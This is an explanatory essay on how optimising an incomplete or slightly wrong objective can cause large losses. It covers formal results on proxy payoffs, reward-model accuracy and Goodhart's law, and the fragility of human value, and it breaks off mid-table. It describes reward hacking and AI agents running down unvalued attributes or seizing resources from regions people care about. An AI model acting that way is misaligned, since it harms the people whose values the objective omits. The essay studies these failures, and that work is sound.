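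The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states with a true payoff of at least u, one has the highest stated payoff. If the floor is low enough, lowering an unmentioned attribute from that state frees resources for a mentioned one. The resulting state has a higher stated payoff than any feasible state with a true payoff of at least u. An optimiser approaching the highest stated payoff must therefore eventually exceed the stated payoff of the first state, and every feasible state that exceeds it has a true payoff below u. The proof doesn't depend on the optimiser's algorithm, so a different way of searching would not avoid the result.

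Without compactness, an incomplete payoff can be harmless however low the floors are. Neth gives an example in which x + y can be at most 5, the true payoff is x + 2y and the stated payoff is y. The optimiser lowers x to its floor to make room for more y. Each unit of x it gives up allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much to the true payoff, so people are better off the lower the floor is. Compactness fails because x can keep falling forever without reducing the true payoff. For example, the states (−6, 5) and (−96, 50) both satisfy the constraint and have a true payoff of 4.

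The two examples differ in their rates of exchange. In the harmful one, each further unit of happiness requires a larger sacrifice than the last, while in the harmless one the rate is constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if three conditions are met. The true payoff and the cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. The cost of each attribute must always rise at some minimum rate. Each attribute's sensitivity must never increase as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. An attribute satisfies this last condition if people value each extra unit less and less, or if each extra unit costs more and more. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The happiness and beauty example is compact even though its cost has no minimum rate of increase, since 2^y flattens out as y falls.

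Such losses can also occur in this kind of model when the list of attributes is complete. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework but gives the agent every attribute that humans care about, and still finds conditions under which optimisation ends in catastrophe.

### How much the assumptions do

The peer reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, raised few doubts about the proofs but disagreed about their importance. One wrote that the "component-wise strict increase assumptions are doing a lot of work". The same reviewer restated Theorem 1 as the claim that if moving in some direction always increases what one can gain in other directions, an optimal agent will move as far as possible in that direction. Another reviewer called it unjustified to assume that the true payoff always rises with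 each attribute.

The second complaint doesn't affect Theorem 1, because the proof doesn't use the true payoff. But the theorem assumes that the cost rises with every attribute, which makes mentioned and unmentioned attributes compete for resources. If an attribute doesn't add to the cost, cutting it frees no resources, so the optimiser has no reason to change it.

An attribute the payoff leaves out can help the ones it includes. Suppose a factory's payoff counts output but not its workers' health. If sick workers produce less, the factory will spend something on their health anyway. It will stop when another unit of health costs more than it returns in output. At that point, health may be far below what the workers want, but it is well above the lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this case because in it better health can only add to the cost.

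Economists distinguish two situations in models of employees with several tasks, a line of work that goes back to Holmström and Milgrom in 1991. Two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and *complements* if it lowers that cost (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). Rewarding only one of two substitutes draws effort away from the other, while the unrewarded task may benefit if the two are complements.

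*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relaxes a different assumption, that the agent responds only to the stated payoff, as the robot does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Wang and Huang's agent responds both to its evaluation and to its principal's values, which it has partly absorbed. It divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each. A dimension that the evaluation leaves out has a reduced weight, so the agent puts too little effort into it but does not necessarily abandon it.

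Suppose the agent has ten units of effort for two dimensions that matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only the first. An agent guided half by the evaluation and half by its principal's values would give the two dimensions weights of 1 and 0.5, and would spend 8 units on the first and 2 on the second, although the best split is 5 and 5. If the agent had absorbed none of its principal's values, it would spend all ten units on the first dimension, as Theorem 1 predicts.

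The square root makes the first bit of effort extremely productive, so the second dimension always gets some effort in this example. If the first units of effort bring only modest returns, the agent may put no effort into a dimension even though it gives that dimension some weight. Wang and Huang also discuss dimensions that improve together, such as accuracy and coherence, which both benefit from careful reasoning. An unevaluated dimension can then "free-ride" on the effort spent on an evaluated one. They state in a remark, without proof, that underinvestment persists as long as the correlation is imperfect. Judging by the factory example, the shortfall could vary greatly from case to case.

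One NeurIPS reviewer rejected the set-up because it assumes a system that can perform arbitrary tasks, which no system at the time could do. The recommender doesn't need that ability, because it can reduce diversity by ranking posts. But an optimiser can run down only the attributes it can affect, and a narrow system can affect fewer of them.

### When the designers end up worse off

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition to explain why the result is bad.

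Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm, because a high enough floor can leave people no worse off than they started. Take the happiness and beauty example with both floors at zero, which satisfies compactness. Wherever the optimiser starts, it ends with happiness (x) at about 4.25 and beauty (y) at zero. If it starts from (3, 3), the true payoff falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts from (2, 2), the true payoff rises from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off despite losing all their beauty.

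The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes every true payoff that has a lower limit. Suppose that nothing could be worse than −100. The set of feasible states worth at least −100 then includes every feasible state, and it is unbounded if one ignores the floors, so it isn't compact. Neth illustrates this by putting x + y through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes all numbers into the range between 0 and 1 while preserving their order. The optimiser ends up in the same corner as before, which still ranks below (3, 3), but compactness no longer holds.

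These objections count against compactness as an account of ordinary harm, where an optimiser leaves people somewhat worse off. They are weaker against Theorem 2 itself. A payoff with a lower limit can't produce unlimited losses, so a theorem about unlimited losses is right to exclude it, and the theorem explicitly requires a low floor. The mistake is to read the theorem as a prediction that any incomplete objective will eventually make things worse.

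Neth proposes two other conditions. One is *Minimal Balance*, which holds if, in every feasible state with the highest possible true payoff, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, all the unmentioned attributes are at their floors in the optimiser's final state. Under Minimal Balance, that state therefore can't have the highest possible true payoff, so regret is greater than zero. The recommender satisfies the condition because diversity and well-being are both at 5 in its best state.

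Minimal Balance fails when the unmentioned attribute isn't worth the resources it takes. In another of Neth's examples, the true payoff is x + 2y, the stated payoff is y, the floors are zero, and a state is feasible if 2^(x+3) + 2^y is at most 20. Even at its floor, x uses 8 of the 20 available units, and the resources needed to raise it would add more to the true payoff if used for y. The best state therefore has x at zero, which is where the optimiser puts it. This example satisfies compactness, so compactness doesn't guarantee regret when the floors are high.

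*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor has a lower true payoff than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The condition holds from (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

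Neth measures the two kinds of shortfall separately. His *ideal proxy loss* is the same as regret. His *actual proxy loss* is the true payoff of the starting state minus that of the state the optimiser reaches. The best state in the example has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64, so regret is 2.4 from either starting point. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Someone who could discover the true payoff and optimise that instead should be willing to give up as much as 2.4 in true payoff to do so, even from (2, 2), where the incomplete payoff seems to be working.

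Actual Balance is sufficient for a decline but not necessary, as the recommender example shows. A platform with no diversity could still have the other three attributes at 5.77 each, for a true payoff of 17.3, which is above the initial 16. The same is true of well-being, so neither attribute satisfies the condition. The designers still end up at 14.1, because the system runs down both diversity and well-being. By Theorem 1, the optimiser drives every unmentioned attribute to its floor, so a decline is guaranteed if every feasible state with all of them at their floors is worse than the initial state.

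Neth's case for Actual Balance is that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. He compares it to Chesterton's fence, which one shouldn't remove before learning why somebody built it. For Minimal Balance, he suggests imagining the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where a good settlement would be unlikely to leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. These arguments make the conditions plausible, but anyone applying them to a particular objective still has to check that they hold. Actual Balance in particular depends on how well people were using their resources beforehand. The state (3, 3) uses 16 of the 20 units available and (2, 2) uses only 8, so optimising even a badly incomplete payoff has far more room to improve on (2, 2).

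Both conditions have the advantage of needing less precision about value than compactness does. Checking Actual Balance takes only a ranking of states from better to worse, and checking Minimal Balance takes only knowing which states are best. Compactness depends on the actual numbers, which is why the sigmoid could destroy it without changing anybody's preferences.

### Must the true payoff fall?

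Stuart Armstrong's blog post *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first, which Armstrong calls a tautology, is that maximising the stated payoff raises the true payoff less than maximising the true payoff would. The second is that, under strong optimisation, the true payoff slows down and eventually falls. The second claim can be false, because for some pairs of payoffs the true payoff speeds up instead. The nail factory with its sign reversed was an artificial example, but Armstrong also gives a more natural one. Someone who wants to raise the average welfare of a population might tell an optimiser to raise the welfare of the worst-off person. The average can't be lower than the minimum, so if the minimum rises without limit, the average must too.

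Even this example is less certain when resources are limited. If a small improvement for the worst-off person takes a great deal from everyone else, the average can keep falling while the optimiser makes that trade.

A reader's comment under the post suggests a case that does fit a fixed budget. The true payoff is X² + Y and the stated payoff is X. The comment doesn't specify the budget, so suppose that X + Y is at most 10 and neither is negative.

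| X | Y | True payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |

X and Y compete for every unit of resource, and the optimiser runs Y down to zero, as Theorem 1 requires. The true payoff dips slightly at first and then climbs to the highest value the budget allows. Someone who judged the stated payoff by its early results would have abandoned it just before the true payoff began to rise. The comment compares this to a game with a beginner's strategy and an expert one, in which skill at the expert strategy is the stated payoff. Competition for resources is therefore not enough to make an omission harmful. The recommender got worse because each further gain in revenue required a larger loss of diversity, whereas here each additional unit of X is worth more than the one before.

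Armstrong concludes that anyone who expects the true payoff to fall is relying on special knowledge about human values, which needs to be spelled out. Several readers disagreed. One replied that Goodhart's law began as an observation, and that examples would not all point the same way without some mechanism behind them. Another argued that the true payoff should be expected to fall by default, because strong optimisation takes the world far from the conditions in which the stated and true payoffs were correlated. Unless there is a good reason for the correlation to last, it disappears, and the true payoff drifts back towards its mean. This explanation doesn't require competition for resources, but it predicts a fall only if the true payoff started above that mean. A third reader compared optimisation to shooting at a target, where a slight error of aim still leaves the shot near the bullseye.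 On this view, disaster comes from forgetting a whole dimension, as if one aimed the bullet correctly but never set how far it should go.

Competition for resources would explain why an optimiser runs down what its payoff omits, but this competition has to be shown to occur in the case at hand. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) try to show this for very powerful agents. Their model divides the world into regions. The agent's payoff is a sum of terms, one for each region, and the agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term never changes. Actions in a region can use up or yield resources, and the agent can spend what it gains in one region on another.

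The simplest illustration is a world made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose its payoff is the number of 1s in region A, which starts as four 0s, and it is indifferent to region B, which also holds four bits. If the agent leaves B alone, the most it can score is 2, by burning two of A's bits to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four bits in B, it can turn every bit in A into a 1 and score 4, but this destroys any pattern in B that somebody valued.

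Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to a region will always extract resources from it if the resources gained cover those spent on extraction and allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. The theorem also covers an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's payoff. In the example the gain is 2, so an agent would still burn at least one of region B's bits if B's state could never change its payoff by as much as 2.

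Making the agent care more about the region doesn't ensure that it leaves the region as the inhabitants want it. If the agent also values 1s in region B, it will turn some of B's bits into 1s and burn others, leaving at most one 0. Inhabitants who valued a particular mixture of 0s and 1s would still lose it.

These results count against the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that resources are so plentiful that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. An agent that can collect energy from the asteroid belt can also collect it from the Earth. Anyone who argues that it would spare the Earth has to show that the Earth's resources aren't worth taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

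Their argument assumes an agent that finds the best possible strategy, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show when a more limited system would begin to behave this way. It also assumes that taking resources by force uses up fewer resources than any other way of getting them. In their model, the agent trades with the inhabitants of a region as long as trade brings in more than seizure would, so a weaker agent may leave the region largely intact even though its payoff doesn't mention the region.

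## How can a small omission cause a large loss?

When the booking program ignored quiet, the traveller could lose at most the thirty dollars that quiet was worth to her. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, people lost a hundred units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness. The two cases differ in how far the omitted component can vary. If it varies little across the available outcomes and is added to the other components, the loss is small however hard the optimiser searches.

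### When small means safe

Suppose T = P + V, and V lies between 0 and c at every outcome. Let x be the outcome the optimiser picks and y the one with the highest true payoff. Then regret is

T(y) − T(x) = [P(y) − P(x)] + [V(y) − V(x)].

The first bracket is at most zero, because the optimiser chose x to maximise the stated payoff. The second is at most c, because V(y) is at most c and V(x) is at least zero. Regret is therefore at most c.

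The limit on regret depends only on the spread of V, which is the difference between its highest and lowest values. If quiet were worth between 1,000 and 1,003 units at every hotel, regret still could not exceed 3. If the stated payoff is never more than e above or below the true one, V lies between −e and e, so regret is at most 2e. The proof doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, so the limit is the same however many hotels there are.

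A large loss can therefore happen only if V is large somewhere, V and P combine other than by addition, or the optimiser gives up V many times.

### Small on average, large somewhere

Designers seldom know V at every outcome, and usually know only an average or an error rate on a sample. Suppose the program chooses among 1,000 hotels and its payoff omits fire safety. One hotel has no fire exits, which the traveller would count as a loss of 500 units, and the rest are equally safe. Averaged over the hotels, the stated payoff is wrong by only half a unit, or five dollars. But if the hotel without exits has the highest stated payoff, at 12 against 10 for the next best, the program books it and regret is 498. In general, an average error of e over n equally weighted outcomes allows regret of up to n × e, so for a given average error, the maximum regret grows with the number of options.

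*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* calculates how strict a test must be to rule out the worst cases. In its first model, the world has finitely many states, which humans and an AI agent each rate from 0 to 1. Researchers deploy the agent only if its ratings differ from the humans' on at most a fraction β of the states. The agent's payoff is *catastrophic* if optimising it ever harder reduces expected human value to the value of the worst state, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

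Theorem 4.1 covers the case where humans don't rate all states alike and consider none of them perfect. A catastrophic payoff can then pass the test exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states, meaning the test allows at least one mistake. One such payoff copies the human ratings but changes the rating of the worst state to 1. An agent with this payoff is wrong about only that state, but ranks it above all the others.

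The paper's example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Diverting a train onto the side track slows it down, and diverting both trains makes them crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans on three of the four states, so it passes any test with β of a quarter or more. A junction with twenty switches has about a million configurations, and researchers would have to rule out a mistake about any of them.

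The damage depends on how hard the agent optimises. One of the paper's models of optimisation multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × rating), where k represents optimising power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the four states start out equally likely, the results are as follows.

| Power (k) | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent used the human ratings |
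|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

At low power, optimising the faulty ratings is only slightly worse than having no optimiser, because the agent still avoids the two slower states somewhat. Most of the harm comes at higher power, as the crash replaces every other outcome.

The threshold can be higher if humans consider some states perfect. Theorem 4.2, which requires at least three different human ratings, raises it to one more than the number of perfect states, divided by the total number of states. No rating can exceed 1, so a catastrophic payoff must also underrate every perfect state, or the optimiser might choose one of those instead. With 20 perfect states out of 100, any β below 21% rules out a total catastrophe, though smaller losses are still possible.

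These theorems concern payoffs that misjudge states for any reason, and an omission can produce the same pattern. Suppose an express is waiting behind the two trains and can pass only if both leave the main line. A payoff that counts the delays to all three trains but leaves out collisions could give the agent's ratings in the table. The omitted component would be 0 in the first three states but −1 in the last, a loss as large as the whole scale in the state that the agent prefers.

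### A spike that tests miss

The paper's second model describes the world by a fixed number of continuous quantities, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Ratings also vary continuously, and each party's ratings must reach 0 in some state and 1 in another. The test samples states at random and requires the chance of a disagreement larger than α to be below β. Theorem 5.1 states that a catastrophic payoff can pass for any positive α and β, however small.

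The construction starts by trimming the highest and lowest human ratings by at most half of α, which is too little for the test to detect. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, and another that falls to 0 elsewhere so that the ratings still cover the full range. Both spikes can be so narrow that a random sample hits them with probability below β. Because of the trimming, only the worst state is now rated 1, so a strong enough optimiser ends up there.

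If the world is a line of length 1 and the upward spike is 0.0004 wide, a tester who draws a thousand random states will miss it about two times in three. With more dimensions, a much wider spike can stay hidden. In ten dimensions, a cube whose sides are a tenth of the world's width fills only one ten-billionth of the world's volume.

Adding the worst state to the test gives only limited protection. Even if the testers sampled only that state, the agent's payoff could peak at a neighbouring state worth almost as little.

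Theorem 5.1 shows that such payoffs exist, but the paper explicitly makes no claim about how often training produces them. It describes its construction as "not particularly natural" and suggests that most natural payoffs that pass a strict test will serve people well. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each payoff that training might produce. One could assume that training favours simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the paper offers no way to choose that language.

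The errors in these theorems can give a high payoff to any chosen state. An omission is more restricted, because the remaining features must combine to give a high stated payoff to a state that lacks the component. It is therefore unlikely to produce the contrived payoff used in the proof. However, a random mistake would seldom affect the highest-rated state, whereas giving up the component often frees resources that raise the stated payoff. When an omission does large harm, it therefore tends to do so near the top of the agent's ranking, among the states that optimisation favours.

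### Including everything at the wrong rate

A designer might hope to prevent this by including every attribute that people value. In the paper's third model, the agent's payoff rises with each of these attributes and can differ from the human payoff only in the trade-offs between them. The example is a restaurant agent whose payoff rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and which must choose between cheap and expensive ingredients.

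Suppose the squares of the two attributes, meals and satisfaction, can add up to at most 100, and the owner values their sum. Her best outcome is 7.07 units of each, worth 14.1. An agent that ignores satisfaction provides 10 units of meals and no satisfaction, worth 10. If the agent gives satisfaction a tenth of the weight of meals, it provides 9.95 units of meals and 1.0 of satisfaction, worth 10.9. That recovers less than a quarter of the value lost by ignoring satisfaction.

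How bad a wrong trade-off can be depends on the *efficient* states, those in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. By Theorem 6.1, if the attributes are bounded, some payoff that rises with every attribute will drive human value down to a given level or below exactly when some efficient state is worth no more than that level. Every efficient state of the restaurant is worth at least 10, so no wrong trade-off can leave the owner with less. A wrong trade-off can drive value to its absolute minimum only if a worst state is also efficient, which is possible but, according to the paper, not very natural.

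### Accurate rewards and poor results

Developers of language models face a version of this problem. They often train a *reward model*, a function learned from people's comparisons of answers that then serves as the stated payoff for further training. They commonly check its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks as people do.

High accuracy may not be enough to prevent a bad choice. Suppose the booking program ranks a hundred quiet hotels correctly relative to each other, but wrongly ranks one noisy hotel above them all. The noisy hotel appears in only 100 of the 5,050 possible pairs of hotels, so the program ranks at least 98% of pairs correctly. It still books the noisy hotel, because it books whichever hotel it ranks first.

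*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that the accuracy of reward models was only weakly correlated with the regret of the systems trained on them. The correlation could be even weaker when the accuracy test used different prompts from those used to judge the trained system. The paper attributes the weak correlation to over-optimisation of an imperfect stated payoff.

The gap has other causes besides misplaced top answers. In the experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the most accurate reward model was not necessarily the most effective, and which one worked best depended on the language model being trained. Progress could also be slow when rewards had low variance, meaning that the reward model gave similar scores to the answers the language model was currently producing. But high variance didn't make up for low accuracy. One reward model had the highest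 variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) found that optimising an imperfect reward beyond some critical point often lowered performance on the true reward, in a wide range of simulated environments and reward functions. All three papers study imperfect rewards in general, so they show that a small measured error can accompany a large regret, but not how much of that regret comes from omissions.

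### When the component multiplies the rest

The value of everything else can depend on a small component. Suppose the booking program leaves out the chance m that a hotel will honour the booking, and a traveller who is turned away gets nothing. The true payoff is then T = P × m, where P is the stated payoff. Hotels A, B and C always honour their bookings, and their stated payoffs are still 10, 9 and 8. Hotel D has a stated payoff of 11, so the program books it however low its m is.

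| m at D | True payoff of D | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 10.45 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

At m = 0.9, D's higher stated payoff almost makes up for the risk, so the traveller loses one dollar, but at m = 0 she loses the whole value of the trip.

When quiet was simply added to the rest, a large enough gain in comfort and price could make up for losing it. No gain can make up for choosing a hotel that never honours its bookings (m = 0). Whether D's stated payoff was 14 or 14,000, the regret would still be 10. If comfort and price mattered a thousand times as much to the traveller, she would still lose at most 3 units from a missing bonus of 3 for quiet, but she would lose 10,000 by choosing a hotel with m = 0.

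A reassuring limit exists here too, as long as the factor never gets close to zero. If P is never negative and m lies between 1 − s and 1 at every outcome, the optimiser's choice x satisfies

T(x) = P(x) × m(x) ≥ P(y) × (1 − s) ≥ T(y) × (1 − s).

The optimiser therefore loses at most a fraction s of the best true payoff. For example, if the factor stays above 0.9, the loss is at most a tenth. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log T = log P + log m, so this is the earlier limit measured in ratios. If m can fall to zero, log m has no lower limit, so the guarantee no longer holds.

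In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the value of humanity's long-term future may depend on many factors multiplied together. These might include how society treats digital minds, which theory of wellbeing it acts on and how it divides the resources of space. A future that does well on most factors could then still lose most of its possible value through a single flaw. If nine factors score 1 and a tenth scores 0.1, their average is 0.91 but their product is 0.1.

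Several moderate flaws can also cause a large loss when factors are multiplied. Ten factors of 0.9 give a product of about 0.35. If five independent factors are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, their average is above 0.5 half the time, but their product is above 0.5 only about once in 1,300 cases.

These calculations assume that the factors multiply. If a society with mistaken views about wellbeing still gets substantial value from its art, friendships and freedom, a sum describes its total value better than a product does. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value gives a way to test the assumption. They call a near-best future a *eutopia*. A future has less than half the value of eutopia if a fifty-fifty gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction would be better than that future for certain. They concede that this makes their conclusion less intuitive, because anyone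 who accepts it has to prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who would refuse that gamble, even after accounting for caution about risk, has reason to doubt that the missing factor is as vital as the product implies.

### Small losses, many times over

The limit of c applies to one choice and one omitted component. If a payoff function leaves out a hundred things, each worth up to 3 units, regret can reach 300. If each booking the program makes can cost a traveller thirty dollars, a million bookings can cost travellers thirty million. Regret is never negative, so good bookings cannot cancel the losses from bad ones.

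The same reasoning applies to an agent that earns a reward at every step. Suppose its stated reward is never more than 0.01 away from the true one. Over a hundred steps, the totals can differ by as much as 1 in either direction, so regret can be as much as 2. This maximum grows with the number of steps, even though the error at each step stays small.

Losses can also compound. A farm's payoff might count the harvest and omit the condition of the soil. If each year's methods remove 1% of the remaining topsoil, hardly anyone would notice the loss from one year to the next. After a hundred years the farm has 37% of its original soil, and after three hundred it has 5%. Soil that was merely valuable at the start becomes vital if the harvest eventually depends on it.

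The component's value can rise in the same way for a single person. The traveller values one quiet night at thirty dollars. A year of noisy nights could ruin her health, which she values at far more than 365 times that amount. Someone who set c by asking her about a single night would underestimate the loss from a year of noise, even after multiplying by the number of nights.

### Is human value fragile?

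Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2009 that losing one of the several parts of human value could make the future worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *An even deeper atheism* and recounts its main examples. A mind without boredom might spend eternity "replaying a single highly optimized experience". A mind that didn't value contact with reality might put people into machines that simulate a good life. A mind that didn't value consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody is conscious.

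The loss in the boredom example can be either small or almost total. Suppose the future has room for 1,000 experiences. An optimiser can repeat the best one, which has a quality of 10, or provide 1,000 different ones with a quality of 9 each. Its stated payoff is total quality, so it chooses repetition.

| How variety matters | Value of repetition | Value of variety | Share lost by repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
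| Not at all | 10,000 | 9,000 | None |
| Adds 2 to each different experience | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9% |
| Repeats of an experience add nothing | 10 | 9,000 | 99.9% |

For simplicity, the second row of the table ignores the bonus for the first occurrence of the repeated experience. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on something like the last row. Someone who sees variety as a bonus would regret the repetition but still consider that future very good.

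Consciousness fits the multiplicative case more easily than contact with reality does, because much of what people value consists of experiences, which require consciousness. A person in an experience machine has no real friends or achievements but may still feel pleasure. If that pleasure has value of its own, losing contact with reality greatly reduces the total value, but not to zero.

People disagree about whether these cases involve a loss. Carlsmith notes that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, hold views on which endless repetition or life in such a machine is perfectly acceptable. For them, the true payoff does not include boredom, so an optimiser that omits it makes no mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a future of nearly identical lives could lose almost all its value if diversity matters morally. The disagreement is partly about what the true payoff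 contains, which theorems about optimisers cannot settle.

### Slightly wrong and missing entirely

The researcher Katja Grace objected that Yudkowsky's examples are quite particular ways of being slightly different, and Carlsmith agrees. Each example removes something completely. Yudkowsky has at times made a broader claim, that if one started with an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and changed it bit by bit, the value produced would fall rapidly.

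The difference between underweighting a component and omitting it matters even when the component is vital. Suppose ten units of resources are split between two goods, x and y, and the true payoff is x × y. The stated payoff is x × y^w, which is correct when w = 1 and omits y when w = 0.

| w | x | y | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 24.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
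| 0.1 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An optimiser with w at half its proper value loses about a ninth of the true payoff, while one that omits y loses everything. This supports Grace. But a designer who gets the weights almost right can still lose everything by using a sum, such as x + 0.9y. Each unit of x then counts for slightly more than a unit of y, so the optimiser spends everything on x and the true payoff is zero. Most people would call this sum, with its nearly equal weights, a closer match than the function with w = 0.5. Whether value is fragile to slight errors therefore depends on which errors count as slight.

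Part of the disagreement is about where payoff functions come from. A person describing a face may forget to mention nostrils, but a program trained on photographs is unlikely to produce faces without them. If AI systems learn values from examples, they might make small errors in many features, as with w = 0.9, and the stories about forgotten boredom would be a poor guide.

This argument has some force against using hand-written lists to model the problem, but it is less convincing about optimisation. A program that generates faces usually aims for typical ones. When researchers instead search for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they often get patterns that look like noise, much like the spike in Theorem 5.1. Learning from examples also can't reveal the value of something that never varies in them, so the developers who tested only quiet hotels could not learn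 how much quiet matters from those examples. The weak correlation between reward models' accuracy and regret suggests that a learned function's performance on ordinary examples does not determine how it will score extreme ones.

### Would the argument condemn other people too?

*Extremal Goodhart*, a variant of Goodhart's law, is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen. One of Armstrong's readers argues similarly that strong optimisation goes beyond the range where the stated and true payoffs are correlated. If the correlation fails completely there, one should expect the chosen outcome to be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter, which for most people is very little.

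Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it leaves open when and why the correlation fails. The limit proved earlier shows that if the missing component adds at most c everywhere, the outcome with the highest stated payoff is always within c of the best, so the correlation can't break down in the way the argument requires. Extremal Goodhart needs the error to become large in unfamiliar outcomes. That may well happen, but it is an additional claim about the payoffs that extreme optimisation alone doesn't establish.

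Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to humans, whose values differ slightly too. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about many everyday choices, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. If every slight difference is fatal under strong optimisation, most people would have as much to fear from one another's ideal futures as from an AI that turns everything into paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. Carlsmith also imagines someone who no longer trusts their future self, because reading a book might change their values a little.

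One response is to claim that humans would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks a great many people would bring about something much better than paperclips, and suggests that wherever the argument fails for differences between humans, it may also fail for some AI systems.

The comparison is useful, but history provides limited evidence for it. No person has ever had the power to optimise the entire future, so the tolerable coexistence of people with different values is weak evidence of what any of them would do without constraints. The two kinds of omission give a more direct test. A future built to another person's taste may still be good by your values if that person gives no weight to something that only adds to them, but if you disagree about a vital component, agreeing on everything else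 may not help.

### How much worth is left

"Large loss" can also mean different things in different claims about fragility. The future Yudkowsky describes contains almost nothing of worth. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure losses against the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, and a future can fall far below that and still be wonderful. Their *common-sense utopia* has a hundred billion happy and free people, little suffering and a restored natural world. On some views, a civilisation that filled a galaxy with equally good lives could be billions of times more valuable. Measured as regret, the utopia would then lose nearly all of the achievable value, even though it would be far better than the present and none of its inhabitants need be unhappy.

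If Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is correct, regret may be enormous, but it doesn't follow that people would have been better off without the optimiser. Neth similarly separates ideal from actual loss.

A society could easily overlook a component of the payoff that later turns out to matter a great deal. Past societies accepted slavery and the subjugation of women, often without seeing that anything was wrong. According to many moral views today, the present world also contains some catastrophe: abortion in pro-life ethics, the deaths of children from preventable diseases in cosmopolitan ethics, and the destruction of ecosystems in environmentalism. These views disagree about which flaw matters, so they can't all be right about the true payoff, but they do give a reason to take hidden flaws seriously.

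The size of the loss also depends on what happens after the first mistake. Fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when the payoff changes slightly. It differs between a single agent that takes control of everything at once and a system that people can inspect and replace. If the developers of the booking program review it after ten bookings and add a term for quiet, the travellers lose at most 30 units between them, but if nobody can change the program, the losses continue for as long as it runs. Correction only works if someone notices what is missing while enough of it is left to recover.

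## How do valuable things get left out of an objective?

People leave valuable components out of a stated payoff for different reasons. They may take a component for granted, never have seen it vary, have no easy way to measure it, or know about it but judge it too small to include. The reason affects who could have noticed the omission, and how early.

### It went without saying

In *The Cost of Subsistence*, the economist George Stigler (1945) looked for the cheapest diet that would keep a man healthy. He used the prices and nutrient contents of 77 foods and the recommended amounts of nine nutrients. His answer cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

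| Food | Amount per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | $13.33 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | $3.84 |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | $4.11 |
| Spinach | 23 lb | $1.85 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | $16.80 |

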